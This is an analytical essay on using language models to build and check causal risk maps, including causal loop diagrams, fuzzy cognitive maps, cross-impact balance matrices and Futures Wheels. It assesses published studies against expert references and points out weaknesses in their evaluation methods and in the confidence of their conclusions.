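The models in these tests had to reproduce diagrams that experts had already drawn. A study at the 2026 System Dynamics conference, *Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models*, instead used a model to review an expert diagram of the risk of power grid outages. The researchers prompted the model many times with either a description of the system or a list of nodes, and compared the resulting diagrams with the experts'. Each link's confidence score was the share of diagrams that contained it. The researchers also grouped similar variable names across the diagrams to find topics the experts might have left out.

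If 45 of the 50 model-drawn diagrams contain an arrow from heatwaves to transformer failures and the experts' diagram does not, somebody should ask the experts why. Somebody should also ask about any link that the experts drew and the model never did, although it may simply reflect local knowledge. The scores help decide which links to discuss first, but they measure how consistently the model draws a link, and a model can make the same mistake in most of its diagrams.

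*A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning* (Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues, also 2026) combined expert and model work in a single diagram of population change. The team began with a short written hypothesis about falling birth rates and ageing. Experts then drew a diagram over three sessions and a workshop, using a procedure called group model building. GPT-4o drew a second diagram from the same hypothesis. Some variables and directions in the GPT-4o diagram were ambiguous and some loops did not close, so the team asked the model to correct or explain them.

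The experts concentrated on policy and social conditions, while GPT-4o's diagram treated fertility as following much the same pattern across societies, driven by modernisation and globalisation. Similarly, in the hurricane maps, general knowledge about storms could obscure what was unusual about Harvey.

The team merged the diagrams and gave ChatGPT a research library that included 28 journal articles and six statistical or institutional reports. ChatGPT had to give a reason and a supporting passage for each change it recommended. A panel of specialists then reviewed the result. Experts in system dynamics asked for a chain of four age groups, so that today's births would affect the number of potential parents two decades later.

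Izadbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the merged diagram is better than either the experts or the model could have produced alone. That is plausible, but they did not score the links or have a second panel compare the merged and original diagrams blind. Both original diagrams also started from a hypothesis that already mentioned reinforcing loops and their causes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a link is real.

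### One logistics question, asked 100 times

Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, compared a model with human analysts on a larger scale. The human analysis was a Swedish study of clothing shipments from China to the Nordic countries. It used Frederic Vester's Sensitivity Model, in which people list a system's important variables, score how strongly each influences the others, and work out each variable's role.

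Pehlke and Jansen had GPT-5 do the same analysis 100 times without seeing the human variables. In each run, GPT-5 listed at least five interested parties, such as a carrier or a retailer, and proposed three to five variables from the viewpoint of each. After merging duplicates, it scored every ordered pair of variables from 0 (no influence) to 3 (a small change in the first causes a large change in the second) and gave each influence a positive or negative sign. A program then assigned the roles based on the totals.

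An example with invented scores shows how this works. Each row gives the influence of one variable on the others.

| | Fuel price | Freight rates | Share sent by air | Active sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | – | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Freight rates | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Share sent by air | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Passive sum | 0 | 4 | 3 | |

The active sum measures how much a variable influences the others, and the passive sum measures how much they influence it. Both average 2.33 here. The fuel price has a high active sum and a low passive sum, so it is "active", a possible lever. Freight rates have a low active sum and a high passive sum, so they are "reactive", an indicator to watch. A second analyst might draw the same arrows but score the influence of freight rates on air transport as 3 instead of 2. That one-point difference would raise the active sum for freight rates to 3, above the new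 average of 2.67, and change their role to "critical", meaning that they both drive the system and respond to it.

An average run included counterparts for 55.5% of the 26 factors in the human study, or about 14. The number ranged from 6 to 21, so a single run could have given a very different impression. Fuel prices appeared in 99% of runs. Matched factors had the same role as in the human study 57% of the time. Multiplying the two averages suggests that a typical run included only about 8 of the 26 factors in the same role.

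The matching was lenient. A program compared the meanings of the factor names and accepted any pair with a similarity of at least 0.50, and several human factors could match the same GPT-5 factor. Botello and colleagues used the same threshold for flexibility but note that most studies require 0.7 or more. The overlap also measures only how many human factors the model found, not how many others it added.

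More importantly for a risk map, the 55.5% covers only the nodes, because Pehlke and Jansen did not compare the arrows. A run could match all 26 factors and connect them quite differently. Their closest test of the arrows was role agreement, because the roles depend on the scores, but as the freight example shows, roles can differ when the arrows agree.

### How half the factors can earn a full score

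Pehlke and Jansen also had another version of the model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade each run and a reconstruction of the human study on eight criteria. The runs averaged 92.97 out of 100, and the reconstruction scored 93.

This does not contradict the overlap of 55.5%, because the judge graded whether an analysis had clear boundaries, a coherent causal structure, feedback loops and practical recommendations. The criteria deliberately excluded whether its content matched that of the human study. Two analyses could therefore receive the same grade even if their content differed.

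The score of 92.97 is doubtful even as a measure of form. The judge gave the runs an average of 11.18 points out of 14 for scenario design, although Pehlke and Jansen had left out the steps of Vester's method that develop and simulate scenarios. The human study, which did include scenarios, got 13, less than two points more. A judge from the same model family may also give higher scores to the kind of analysis it would produce.

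Pehlke and Jansen conclude that GPT-5 can apply the method and not merely imitate its results. The evidence supports the narrower claim that GPT-5 reliably produces output that looks like a competent sensitivity analysis. Anyone deciding whether to trust a particular arrow therefore has reason to be cautious, because the worst runs may look almost as professional as the best.

### When the model and the experts disagree

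In the tests with invented words, any difference from the reference diagram is an error, because the text allows only one answer. In a real system, a difference may arise because the experts missed something. For example, Izadbakhsh and colleagues report that searching the literature added balancing loops missing from the earlier diagrams.

The model and the experts may also have drawn the system's boundary differently. Of the 26 factors in the Swedish study, 18 described the transport system and 8 described the company, including its public image. The company factors came from a later analysis, while the prompt to GPT-5 was about a transport flow. GPT-5 matched 62.9% of the transport factors and 38.8% of the company ones. The 62.9% is the fairer figure, because leaving out the company's image isn't a mistake about transport, but a company that wanted advice about its own decisions would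 still need the missing factors.

Experts can also choose different levels of detail. Botello and colleagues argue that a diagram with ten variables can be as valid as one with fewer if the extra variables fit into the same loops. They therefore scored GPT-4o's diagrams partly on the number of loops of each kind. With R and B for the reinforcing and balancing loops in the reference diagram, and r and b for those in the model's, the score is:

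score = ½ × [(1 − |R − r| / R) + (1 − |B − b| / B)]

If R or B is zero, the formula divides by 1. If the reference has one reinforcing loop and one balancing loop, a diagram with one of each scores 1, however many variables it has, and a diagram with one reinforcing loop and four balancing loops scores −0.5. A diagram of a different subject could also score 1, so Botello and colleagues also had people rate the diagrams, checking whether the variables and links made sense.

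GPT-5's 55.5% match with the Swedish team's factors is hard to judge without knowing how far two groups of human modellers would agree. It would be excellent if a second Swedish team had matched 60% of the first team's factors, but would look poor if that team had matched 90%. Pehlke and Jansen argue that human workshops vary too, which is surely right, but they had only one human analysis and so could not measure how much.

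Other human references don't show this variation either. For the texts about Lake Urmia, three modellers coded the links independently and then resolved their differences, so Hosseinichimeh and colleagues scored SD Bot against a consensus that the individual modellers might not have matched. Liu (2024), in *A Multi-dimensional index for evaluating Systems Thinking Skills from Textual Data*, presents maps of two people's answers as examples of varied perspectives on the same story, but those people were not expert modellers, so their differences don't measure how much experts vary. A proper test would have two expert teams map the same system separately, then score their maps against each other and the model's map against both.

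### From one field to several

The ability to translate plain causal sentences should carry over to cross-domain maps, because invented words such as "frimbulators" and "whatajigs" belong to no field. A model that can assign the right sign to a link between these can presumably do the same for drought and public debt if a text states the link as simply, but reports about real crises seldom do.

The results on choosing nodes apply less well to cross-domain maps. A clothing shipment has a start, an end and a limited number of participants, but a map that includes drought, debt and unrest has no obvious boundary. GPT-5's lower score on the company factors suggests that a model finds fewer of the factors outside the scope of the question. Someone asking about the causes of a food crisis may therefore get a detailed account of farming and little about banking. Cross-domain maps also tend to be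 large, and SD Bot's recall was lowest on the largest diagrams, although a current model would probably do better.

The reference maps are likely to be weaker too, because experts know their own fields best and may overlook links to others. A true cross-domain link that a model finds is therefore especially likely to be marked as spurious. A false link may also survive review if nobody on the panel knows both fields.

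Feedback makes this worse, because whether a loop amplifies or dampens a change depends on the signs of all its links. For example, a poor harvest can increase food imports, which increase government debt, which reduces spending on irrigation, which makes the next harvest worse. This loop is reinforcing because it has an even number of negative links (harvest to imports and debt to irrigation). An agronomist could check the link from irrigation to harvests and an economist the link from imports to debt, but neither could tell from that link alone whether the loop would deepen the crisis or dampen it.

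## Risk maps that are run forward to produce scenarios

A program can follow the arrows in a risk map and show where they lead, so nobody has to judge a feedback loop by eye. The user switches on a drought or a debt crisis, and the program passes its effects along the links step by step. The state in which the map settles becomes a scenario of where the system might end up. Running a map also makes a wrong link more harmful. In a printed diagram, the link misinforms readers about one connection, but when the map is run, its effect can reach every node downstream and, if the link closes a loop, return to where it started.

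### A drought that never ends

Fuzzy cognitive maps are among the simplest maps that run. Bart Kosko, an engineer at the University of Southern California, introduced them in 1986. Every link has a weight between −1 and 1 for its polarity and strength, and every node has a value between 0 (off) and 1 (on). At each step, the program works out a new value for each node j from the nodes i that point to it:

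new value of j = Φ(sum of [value of i × weight of the link from i to j])

The function Φ maps the sum to a value from 0 to 1. In the on-off version, Φ gives 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise.

Take a map with two links, both of weight 1: drought raises food prices, and food prices raise unrest. A single drought runs through it like this:

| Step | Drought | Food prices | Unrest |
|---|---|---|---|
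| 0 | on | off | off |
| 1 | off | on | off |
| 2 | off | off | on |
| 3 | off | off | off |

The drought switches off after step 0 because nothing on the map keeps it going, and after three steps the shock has died out. All eight of the map's possible starting states end with everything off.

Adding one spurious link, from unrest to drought, turns the temporary shock into a permanent crisis. Steps 0 to 2 stay the same, but at step 3 unrest switches the drought back on, and the map cycles through drought, prices and unrest forever. The map now has four possible long-run outcomes instead of one: everything off, everything on, this cycle, and a second cycle in which two of the three nodes are always on.

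A careless merge could create an arrow from riots to drought, even though riots don't cause drought. This could happen if one report described rioters wrecking a pumping station and causing a water shortage, and the merge treated "water shortage" and "drought" as one node.

Clamping, a common way of running these maps, would hide the error. To model a lasting drought, a modeller can clamp the drought node, which means holding it on at every step. Prices then come on at step 1 and unrest at step 2, and all three nodes stay on, with or without the false link. The two maps give different results only for the one-off drought.

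### Imperfect copies of a stroke map

In *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026) give an idea of how errors affect a larger map. They took a published map of 13 factors in strokes and made seven imperfect copies to represent seven experts. In each copy, every link had a 10% chance of having its sign reversed and a 10% chance of being removed, and they added a little noise to all the weights. About four in five links therefore stayed mostly intact. This error rate is lower than in the hurricane maps, where a third of GPT-5.5's arrows were not in the reference map.

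The copies behaved differently in the long run. Apart from the state with everything off, one copy had a single fixed state, another had only a three-step cycle, and a third had two fixed states and a five-step cycle.

The researchers then averaged the seven maps in two ways and used each average to see what happens when a person ages. In the first, the node for stroke risk ended up off, so ageing brought no risk of a stroke. In the second, which gave more weight to maps whose answers stood out from the rest, the stroke risk never stayed off. Any doctor can tell which result is wrong, but there may be nobody who can spot a similar error in a cascade from debt to unrest.

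A missing node can distort a scenario as much as a wrong link can. *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures* (Panda and Kosko, 2025) gives the example of a map of dolphins near a shark. When the map includes the shark, the dolphins flee, tire, rest and flee again. If the shark is left out, the map stops changing after two steps, and the dolphins appear to rest permanently.

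Panda and Kosko also hid a different node, the dolphins' habit of clustering together, and had a program work out its links from the behaviour of the other nodes. The rebuilt map produced roughly the right cycles, but its link from fleeing to clustering was +0.83, when the true link was −1. So a map can reproduce a system's behaviour even if some of its links are wrong, which makes a good fit with past events weaker evidence for the individual links than it seems.

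### Turning an essay into a map that runs

Kosko's group has also used language models to draw these maps. *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026) describes a method with three steps. The model lists every noun in a text, keeps those that name things that can increase or decrease and have a causal connection, and then checks each pair for a verb that connects them. It sets the link's weight according to the verb and quotes the passage. The researchers designed these steps because models given a simple prompt often confused positive and negative links and sometimes added links that were not in the text.

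One of the paper's examples suggests that the signs still need checking. The source text explains that ChatGPT's lack of citations makes it hard to tell truth from misinformation. The paper describes the resulting link, from "lack of citations" to "difficulty discerning truth", as negative. But more of the first brings more of the second, so the link is positive by the paper's own definition. Either the model or the paper's description has the sign wrong. Earlier models made mistakes with the same kind of "less X" wording when they drew causal loop diagrams.

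The comparison with a human involved only one person and one paragraph, taken from an article on AI by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors. The person and Gemini 2.5 Pro each drew a map of the paragraph. The person's map had 4 nodes and 5 links, and Gemini's had 5 nodes and 6 links. On the four nodes they shared, both maps settled into the same two-step cycle. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because four on-off nodes have only 16 possible states and, as in the dolphin example, similar cycles can come from different links.

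The maps varied more when the models read the whole article. With the same instructions, Gemini's map had 15 nodes and GPT-4.1's had 20. The combined map had 24, so the two shared 11. When run forward, Gemini's map repeated a four-step cycle and the combined map a two-step one, so the scenario a user got depended partly on which model had read the article.

### From a map to text and back

*Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2025) tested how much of a map is preserved when a language model converts it to text and back. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a map in words, then rebuilt it from that description without seeing the original. The main test used a published map of depression with 14 nodes and 180 links, all positive.

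| | Words in the description | Links in the map | Negative links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | – | 180 | 0 |
| Rebuilt from a stilted description | 824 | 178 | 0 |
| Rebuilt from a natural-sounding one | 602 | 89 | 27 |

The first description covered the links so thoroughly that it was hard to read. Gemini's rewrite in more natural prose lost half of the links but kept most of the strong ones. People who write risk reports also prefer readable prose, so a report may already leave out many of the links its writer had in mind before a model extracts a map from it. The loss was slight on a smaller map of coeliac disease, which had 28 links, and both rebuilt maps had 26.

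The 27 negative links appeared because three nodes had turned into their opposites. For example, "loss of appetite" had become "appetite", and its link to fatigue had changed from 0.8 to −0.8. The two versions mean the same thing as diagrams but behave differently when run. In the original, switching on "loss of appetite" can switch on fatigue. In the rebuilt map, loss of appetite means that "appetite" is off, and a node that is off adds zero to the sum, so it cannot switch on anything. Rewording a node can therefore remove a cause from the simulation even when the diagram's meaning is unchanged, and checking the links one at a time would not reveal the problem.

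The test shows how well Gemini can read its own writing, but a map full of spurious links could survive the trip equally well.

### Seven war maps out of eight

Graham Allison, a political scientist, argues that a rising power and the power it threatens to displace tend to stumble into war, a danger he calls the Thucydides trap. Of the 16 cases he examined, 12 ended in war. In *Beyond DAGs*, Osoba and Kosko (2019) converted by hand his analysis of the United States and China into a fuzzy cognitive map. They ran the 17-factor map from every possible starting state, and only about 19% of those states led to lasting peace.

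They stress that this does not make war 81% likely, because the starting states are not equally probable. They also checked how much the exact weights mattered by rounding every positive weight up to 1 and every negative one down to −1. The share of peaceful outcomes fell only to about 15%, and the same factors, such as distance and nuclear deterrence, still favoured peace. This is decent evidence that the strength of the links matters little in that map. It gives no reassurance about spurious links or wrong signs, because the rounding kept every link and sign.

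In the 2026 version, *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko split Allison's 2015 essay in *The Atlantic* into three overlapping pieces and had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, draw a map of each. They then kept the node for the rising power's ambition switched on and checked whether the node for war stayed on. It did in seven of their eight maps.

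The eight maps are much less independent than that result suggests. Gemini drew only three of them, and the researchers calculated the other five from those three. War stayed on in two of Gemini's maps and off in the third, which was based on the last part of the essay. All three come from a single essay, in which Allison argues that such rivalries usually end in war. If Gemini read it correctly, one would expect a map that ends in war, whether or not Allison is right.

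Clamping matters here too. Without it, the average of the three maps has a single long-run outcome, with everything off, like the drought map before the spurious link was added. War stays on only because the researchers kept ambition on. The result therefore shows only that the essay connects ambition to war, which a reader could have found out without running the map.

The number of long-run outcomes also depended on how the researchers split the essay into pieces. The figures below are for pieces that do not overlap.

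| Number of pieces | Nodes | Links | Long-run outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 19 | 23 | 1 |
| 8 | 25 | 29 | 6 |
| 16 | 28 | 42 | 2 |

Panda and colleagues take the growing numbers of nodes and links as a sign that Gemini captures more of the essay when it reads it in small pieces. They may be right, but they had no reference map, so some of the extra links may be spurious. Gemini's map had six outcomes when the essay was split into eight pieces and two when it was split into sixteen. Both can't match the essay's argument, and the test doesn't show which is closer.

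### Four million scenarios and eleven that fit

Many conditions on a risk map can have more than two states. Cross-impact balance, which the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in the early 2000s, gives each factor several possible states and looks for combinations that support each other. Weimer-Jehle explains in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) that knowledge about political and social systems is often only qualitative. Critics of older cross-impact methods had objected to complex calculations based on expert judgements, whereas his method needs little more than addition.

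The Cascade Institute used it for the Polycrisis Core Model. People filled in this model's scores, so it shows how much depends on them even before a language model is involved. The institute's founder describes version 3.0 in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026). This version divides the world into 11 systems, including the economy, food, health and the world order. Each system has three to five possible states, such as a low, medium or high burden of disease, for a total of 45 states.

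The team assigned 1,832 scores, on a scale from −3 to 3, for how strongly each state of each system would inhibit or promote each state of the other ten systems in 2040. Such scores can come from published research, consultations with experts or "experienced estimation", according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*. The scores for one state's effects on all the states of another system must add up to zero, so a team that scores state collapse as promoting a fragmented world order must also score it as inhibiting some other kind of order.

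A scenario consists of one state for each of the 11 systems, which makes 4,050,000 possible scenarios. To test a scenario, a program adds up the scores that the scenario's states give to every possible state of each system. A scenario is consistent if the state chosen for each system has the highest total in that system or ties for it, and only 11 scenarios meet this condition.

### One judgement and a vanished future

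A small matrix from the institute's slides shows how this works. It has three systems. The first two have states A and B, and the third has A, B and C. Each row gives the effect of one state on the states in the columns.

| | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B | 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | – | – | 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| 1B | – | – | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2A | 1 | −1 | – | – | 2 | −1 | −1 |
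| 2B | 0 | 0 | – | – | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 3A | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 3C | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |

Consider the scenario (A, A, C), which combines 1A, 2A and 3C. For system 1, the rows 2A and 3C add up to 3 for state A and −3 for state B, so A wins, as the scenario requires. A also wins in system 2, by 3 to −3. For system 3, the rows 1A and 2A give:

- State A: −1 + 2 = 1
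- State B: −2 − 1 = −3
- State C: 3 − 1 = 2

State C has the highest score by one point, so (A, A, C) is consistent. The same sums show that (B, A, A) is also consistent and that the other ten scenarios are not.

Suppose a second expert agrees with everything except the effect of 1A on system 3, and scores it (0, −2, 2) instead of (−1, −2, 3). Two scores differ by one point each, and the row still adds up to zero. The totals for system 3 in (A, A, C) become 2, −3 and 1. State A now has the highest total, so the scenario is no longer consistent and only (B, A, A) remains. If (A, A, C) had been the good future and (B, A, A) the bad one, a slight disagreement over one influence would have left only the bad future in the model.

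Analysts also want to know how easily the world might arrive at each consistent scenario. The program starts from every inconsistent scenario and changes its states until it reaches a consistent one. The number of scenarios that end up at a consistent one is its weight. This number depends on the rule for making the changes. A local rule changes only the system that fits worst, while a global rule changes all the badly fitting systems at once. Applied to the original small matrix, and counting the consistent scenarios themselves, the two rules give:

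| Where the 12 scenarios end up | Local rule | Global rule |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A, C) | 5 | 2 |
| (B, A, A) | 7 | 4 |
| Endless alternation between (A, A, A) and (B, A, C) | 0 | 6 |

Both columns use the same scores, so the choice of rule alone explains why the weight of (A, A, C) falls by more than half and a cycle appears.

### How firm is the Hope Attractor?

One of the Polycrisis Core Model's 11 consistent scenarios combines strong democracies, low violence, low inequality, and breakthroughs in clean energy and farming, although the planet still warms by 2.5 to 4°C. The team calls this scenario the Hope Attractor. An attractor is a state towards which a system tends to move. Homer-Dixon calls the scenario "neither speculative nor aspirational" because it emerges from nearly two thousand scientifically grounded judgements, and writes that the model shows it "is real".

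| Scenario | Weight | Share of all scenarios | Total impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal blocs | 1,674,576 | 41.3% | 66 |
| "Mad Max" (general collapse) | 688,451 | 17.0% | 103 |
| Hope Attractor | 51,733 | 1.3% | 85 |

The total impact score measures how strongly the states of a scenario support each other. Very few starting points lead to the Hope Attractor, but by this measure it would be fairly stable once the world got there.

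There is some evidence that the Hope Attractor doesn't depend on a single score. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.5, in which the scenario had the same 11 states. The team must have changed some scores since then, because the total impact scores are different and the collapse scenario now has a different energy system. The older version also gives each scenario a consistency value, which is the smallest lead that any of its states has over the nearest alternative. In the small matrix, this value was 1 for the scenario that vanished and 2 for the one that survived. By this measure, the Hope Attractor was the sturdiest of the 11 scenarios in version 2.5, with a value of 2. Mad Max had a value of 1 and the other nine had 0, which means that each of those nine contained at least one tie.

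A lead of 2 is still small, because moving one point from a state to its rival reduces the lead by 2, and a second such change would make the scenario inconsistent. Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that errors in the scores are generally unbiased and will therefore tend to cancel out. Suppose each of the ten influences on the system with the smallest lead has a 20% chance of being off by one such point, equally often in either direction. These errors are unbiased, yet through this one system alone they would remove the Hope Attractor about 14% of the time. A scenario with a tie would disappear about 35% of the time. (Losing one of the nine would matter less, since they are so similar that the team groups them together as "Illiberal Decline".)

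Bias would be worse, because biased errors add up. In the Hope Attractor, 9 of the 11 systems are in the state that the team scored highest for human wellbeing, and in Mad Max, 7 of the 11 are in the state it scored lowest. Good states may really promote each other on this scale, and so may bad ones. But people who merely believed that would fill in the matrix in much the same way, and a scenario in which nearly everything is good would come out as consistent. The team acknowledges that its members' values inevitably influence their judgement. It is testing the model for bias and plans to publish the matrix with a justification for every score, so that others can enter their own scores. As of the April 2026 slides, it had not yet released the matrix.

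The weight deserves the least confidence. It rose from 11,118 in version 2.5 to 51,733 in version 3.0. Some of that increase may come from new scores, but the team also replaced the global rule with a version of the local one that forbids impossible jumps, and the small matrix shows how much the rule can matter. A weight is also not a probability, because it counts all starting points equally, while the real world has only one. Osoba and Kosko made the same point about their war map. The team is now looking for routes from the present and has found a scenario in the Hope Attractor's basin four steps away, but this doesn't show whether any government could take those steps.

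The scores measure the team's confidence in an influence, not how large the influence is, so a trivial effect that the team is nearly certain of counts for more than an enormous one that it is moderately confident in. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that opposite influences balance, or that nobody knows.

The language used to describe the results is rather strong, given how much they depend on judgement. The 2025 report calls the consistent scenarios the world's most probable futures, and Homer-Dixon (2026) writes in *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* that the model identifies the most plausible ones. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of risk assessment methods, found theoretical arguments that cross-impact analysis is accurate but no empirical studies of its accuracy.

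### Five experts played by one model

The Cascade team needed 18 months of preliminary work before it produced its matrix. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a language model do the whole job for Germany's energy transition up to 2050. They estimate that their method takes days instead of months.

One model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The experts had instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to reach one decision on each item. They chose 15 factors with three states each, then scored the influence of each state on every state of the other factors. This took 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, slightly more than in the Polycrisis Core Model. They also rated their confidence in each score from 1 to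 5.

The program then ran the matrix 10,000 times in five-year steps, with three kinds of random variation:

- It drew each score from a range around the panel's figure, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the most confident scores and 1.5 for the least. The range widened for later years.
- It added "structural shocks" with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the scores, to see whether scenarios stayed consistent if the matrix was slightly wrong.
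- It added "dynamic shocks" to the totals, which could tip the balance between two states that were nearly level. These shocks partly carried over from one period to the next.

Gemini then played ten stakeholders, who chose one of four finalist pathways. It also played three modelling experts, who turned the chosen pathway into figures such as a carbon price.

These stress tests go further than most, but they only vary the scores around Gemini's own values. Suppose Gemini scores an influence as 2 with high confidence when the true value is −2. Random changes of a few tenths of a point will almost never turn 2 into −2, so nearly all of the 10,000 runs will contain the same mistake. The tests therefore cover errors in scores given with low confidence but miss those in scores given with high confidence, including any familiar link that doesn't hold in Germany. Consulting five experts doesn't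 help much either if one model plays them all. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts. This would be a better safeguard, though models trained on similar texts may share some errors.

Ross and Ross present the German case as a proof of concept. They did not compare the panel's factors, scores or scenarios with those of real experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) shows that such a comparison is feasible for simulated panels that estimate probabilities. For a cross-impact matrix, human specialists could score a random sample of the 1,890 influences without seeing Gemini's answers, and researchers could then count how often the two sets of scores differ in sign.

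Ross and Ross provide more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so a reader can look up the argument behind any score. This makes mistakes easier to find, but the same model produced both the arguments and the scores, and a model can easily write a fluent argument for a spurious link.

The chosen pathway also shows how a storyline can be built around a chance event. German climate policy stays at medium strength until 2040 and becomes strict in 2045, and emissions then fall sharply. The panel had made policy one of the factors that can change at random between periods, so the change in 2045 happened by chance and did not follow from any of the scores. The panel also had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, so its choice of one is not a forecast. Ross and Ross warn that causal language in the storyline is only interpretation and that the procedure does not establish causation.

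### Why consistency is no evidence of truth

The consistency test compares a matrix only with itself. Suppose someone swapped the labels "strong democracy" and "nonocracy", the team's word for the near absence of working states, throughout the Polycrisis Core Model. The arithmetic would not change, so there would still be 11 consistent scenarios with the same weights. But in the best of them, a world almost without governments would have low violence, good health and a rules-based international order. This absurd future would be exactly as consistent as the Hope Attractor. The original matrix is better because of the evidence behind its scores, which the test does not assess.

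The same applies to a map that a language model has filled in. A model trained on thousands of similar accounts of how risks interact will tend to produce scores that fit together, because the accounts do. If the accounts share a mistake, the scenarios will contain it and still be consistent. High consistency might even be a reason to check the map more closely, since evidence about food, debt and war seldom fits together so neatly.

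A failed test is more informative than a passed one, though only about the judgements. If a scenario that combines cheap food with a collapse of world trade is inconsistent, either the combination is unlikely or one of the scores is wrong, and the totals help identify which influences to discuss. This can expose contradictions that people would miss among nearly two thousand scores.

But a true description of the world can also be out of equilibrium. The simulated panel began by describing Germany in 2025, the only year in its pathway that anybody could check, and that description was not in equilibrium according to the panel's own matrix.

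## A foresight exercise by simulated agents, judged by experts

Ross and Ross had one model play five experts on German energy but did not compare its answers with those of real people. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) compared simulated agents, which are copies of a language model that each play a role, with 84 people. Both groups were asked to work out what new uses of AI might do to society, and nearly 300 specialists then rated the resulting risks.

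### Consequences of consequences

The task was a Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method that the futurist Jerome Glenn introduced in the early 1970s. Participants write a subject in the middle of a page and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They write the answers in a ring around the subject, then ask the same question about each answer to make a second ring, and again to make a third. The finished wheel is a simple risk map in which every path runs outward from one cause, so it can't show feedback.

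The exercise covered four technologies, each rated on a nine-point scale of technological readiness. Chatbot companions, which talk to lonely people at any hour, are in wide use and score 9. An AI toy that answers children's questions about science scores 7, and a griefbot that imitates a dead relative, using material such as old messages, scores 5. The "Death App", which exists only as an idea from an art exhibition, would match people considering assisted dying with providers and scores 2. Earlier work had advised against simulating the effects of anything below level 4, because people struggle to imagine them. Fröhling and colleagues wanted to see whether agents could simulate the effects of technologies below that level.

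### From a hundred consequences to a list of risks

Each wheel had six agents, all played by GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The only difference between them was one phrase in the prompt, which made an agent alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic about AI. (In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the third-round consequences were risks, with hardly any benefits.) The agents worked separately and saw only their own earlier answers. One path on a griefbot wheel looked roughly like this:

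griefbots → families talk to avatars every day → lawsuits over misused avatars → overloaded courts

For the third round, the prompt defined a systemic consequence as one that can spread at scale and has a significant effect on international markets, or on public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. This definition was adapted from guidance on the EU's AI Act. The prompt also required the agents to write every consequence as a present certainty.

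Each agent then sorted its own third-round consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases. Three of the researchers sorted 75 consequences by hand as a check, and the agents had recognised all 25 that the researchers considered risks. Finally, another model merged the six agents' lists. The team repeated the whole procedure 30 times for each use of AI, at a cost of about seven cents and two minutes per run. The toy produced the fewest items in an average run and the griefbot the most:

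| | Consequences | Risks | Risks after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | 86 | 32 | 27 |
| Griefbot | 110 | 58 | 47 |

The merging prompt removed only items with exactly the same meaning, so some of the risks that Fröhling and colleagues call unique still overlap. The published list of 21 risks from chatbot companions includes three that most people would count as one, or perhaps two: mental health decline burdening healthcare systems, worse physical and mental health increasing healthcare burdens, and mental health emergencies doing the same.

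The runs also produced very similar results. After about 20 of them, further runs added few new risks, and the mix of political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal risks hardly changed from run to run. This suggests that the procedure is stable, but a stable procedure can still repeatedly miss the same kind of risk. None of the 110 agent-generated risks that went to the raters was environmental.

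### The human brainstormers and the raters

For each use, six domain experts and six laypeople built wheels without help, for a total of 48 people. The experts were teachers for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, doctors and nurses for the Death App, and software and design professionals for the chatbot. Another 18 experts and 18 laypeople could ask an AI for ideas while they worked on the toy, the griefbot or the Death App. Everyone worked alone, and the consequences they listed were sorted and merged in the same way as the agents'.

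A panel of 170 domain experts rated the agents' 110 risks, and a separate panel of 120 rated 89 risks that people had come up with. Both panels consisted of managers, designers, developers, lawyers and health workers who used AI in their jobs. The raters did not know whether a risk came from a person or a model. They scored its likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, decided whether it was systemic, and marked how much they agreed with ten statements. One statement was that it is "plausible to assume that the risk follows from the AI use". Rating this is close to judging whether a causal link exists.

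Seven "domain leaders" rated both kinds of risk and discussed the three less mature uses in interviews of 45 to 90 minutes. The term "leaders" slightly overstates their seniority, since four of the seven were doctoral candidates, but they had studied subjects such as mourning practices and AI in palliative care.

### High marks for scale, ordinary marks for plausibility

Fröhling and colleagues report that unaided experts produced 7 to 17 risks per use, far fewer than the 27 to 47 from an average run of six agents. The experts' range seems to leave out the chatbot companion, for which an appendix lists 30 risks from experts. Experts with AI help produced 23 to 32. The number of risks therefore depends a good deal on how much help people have, and is a poor measure of the risks' quality.

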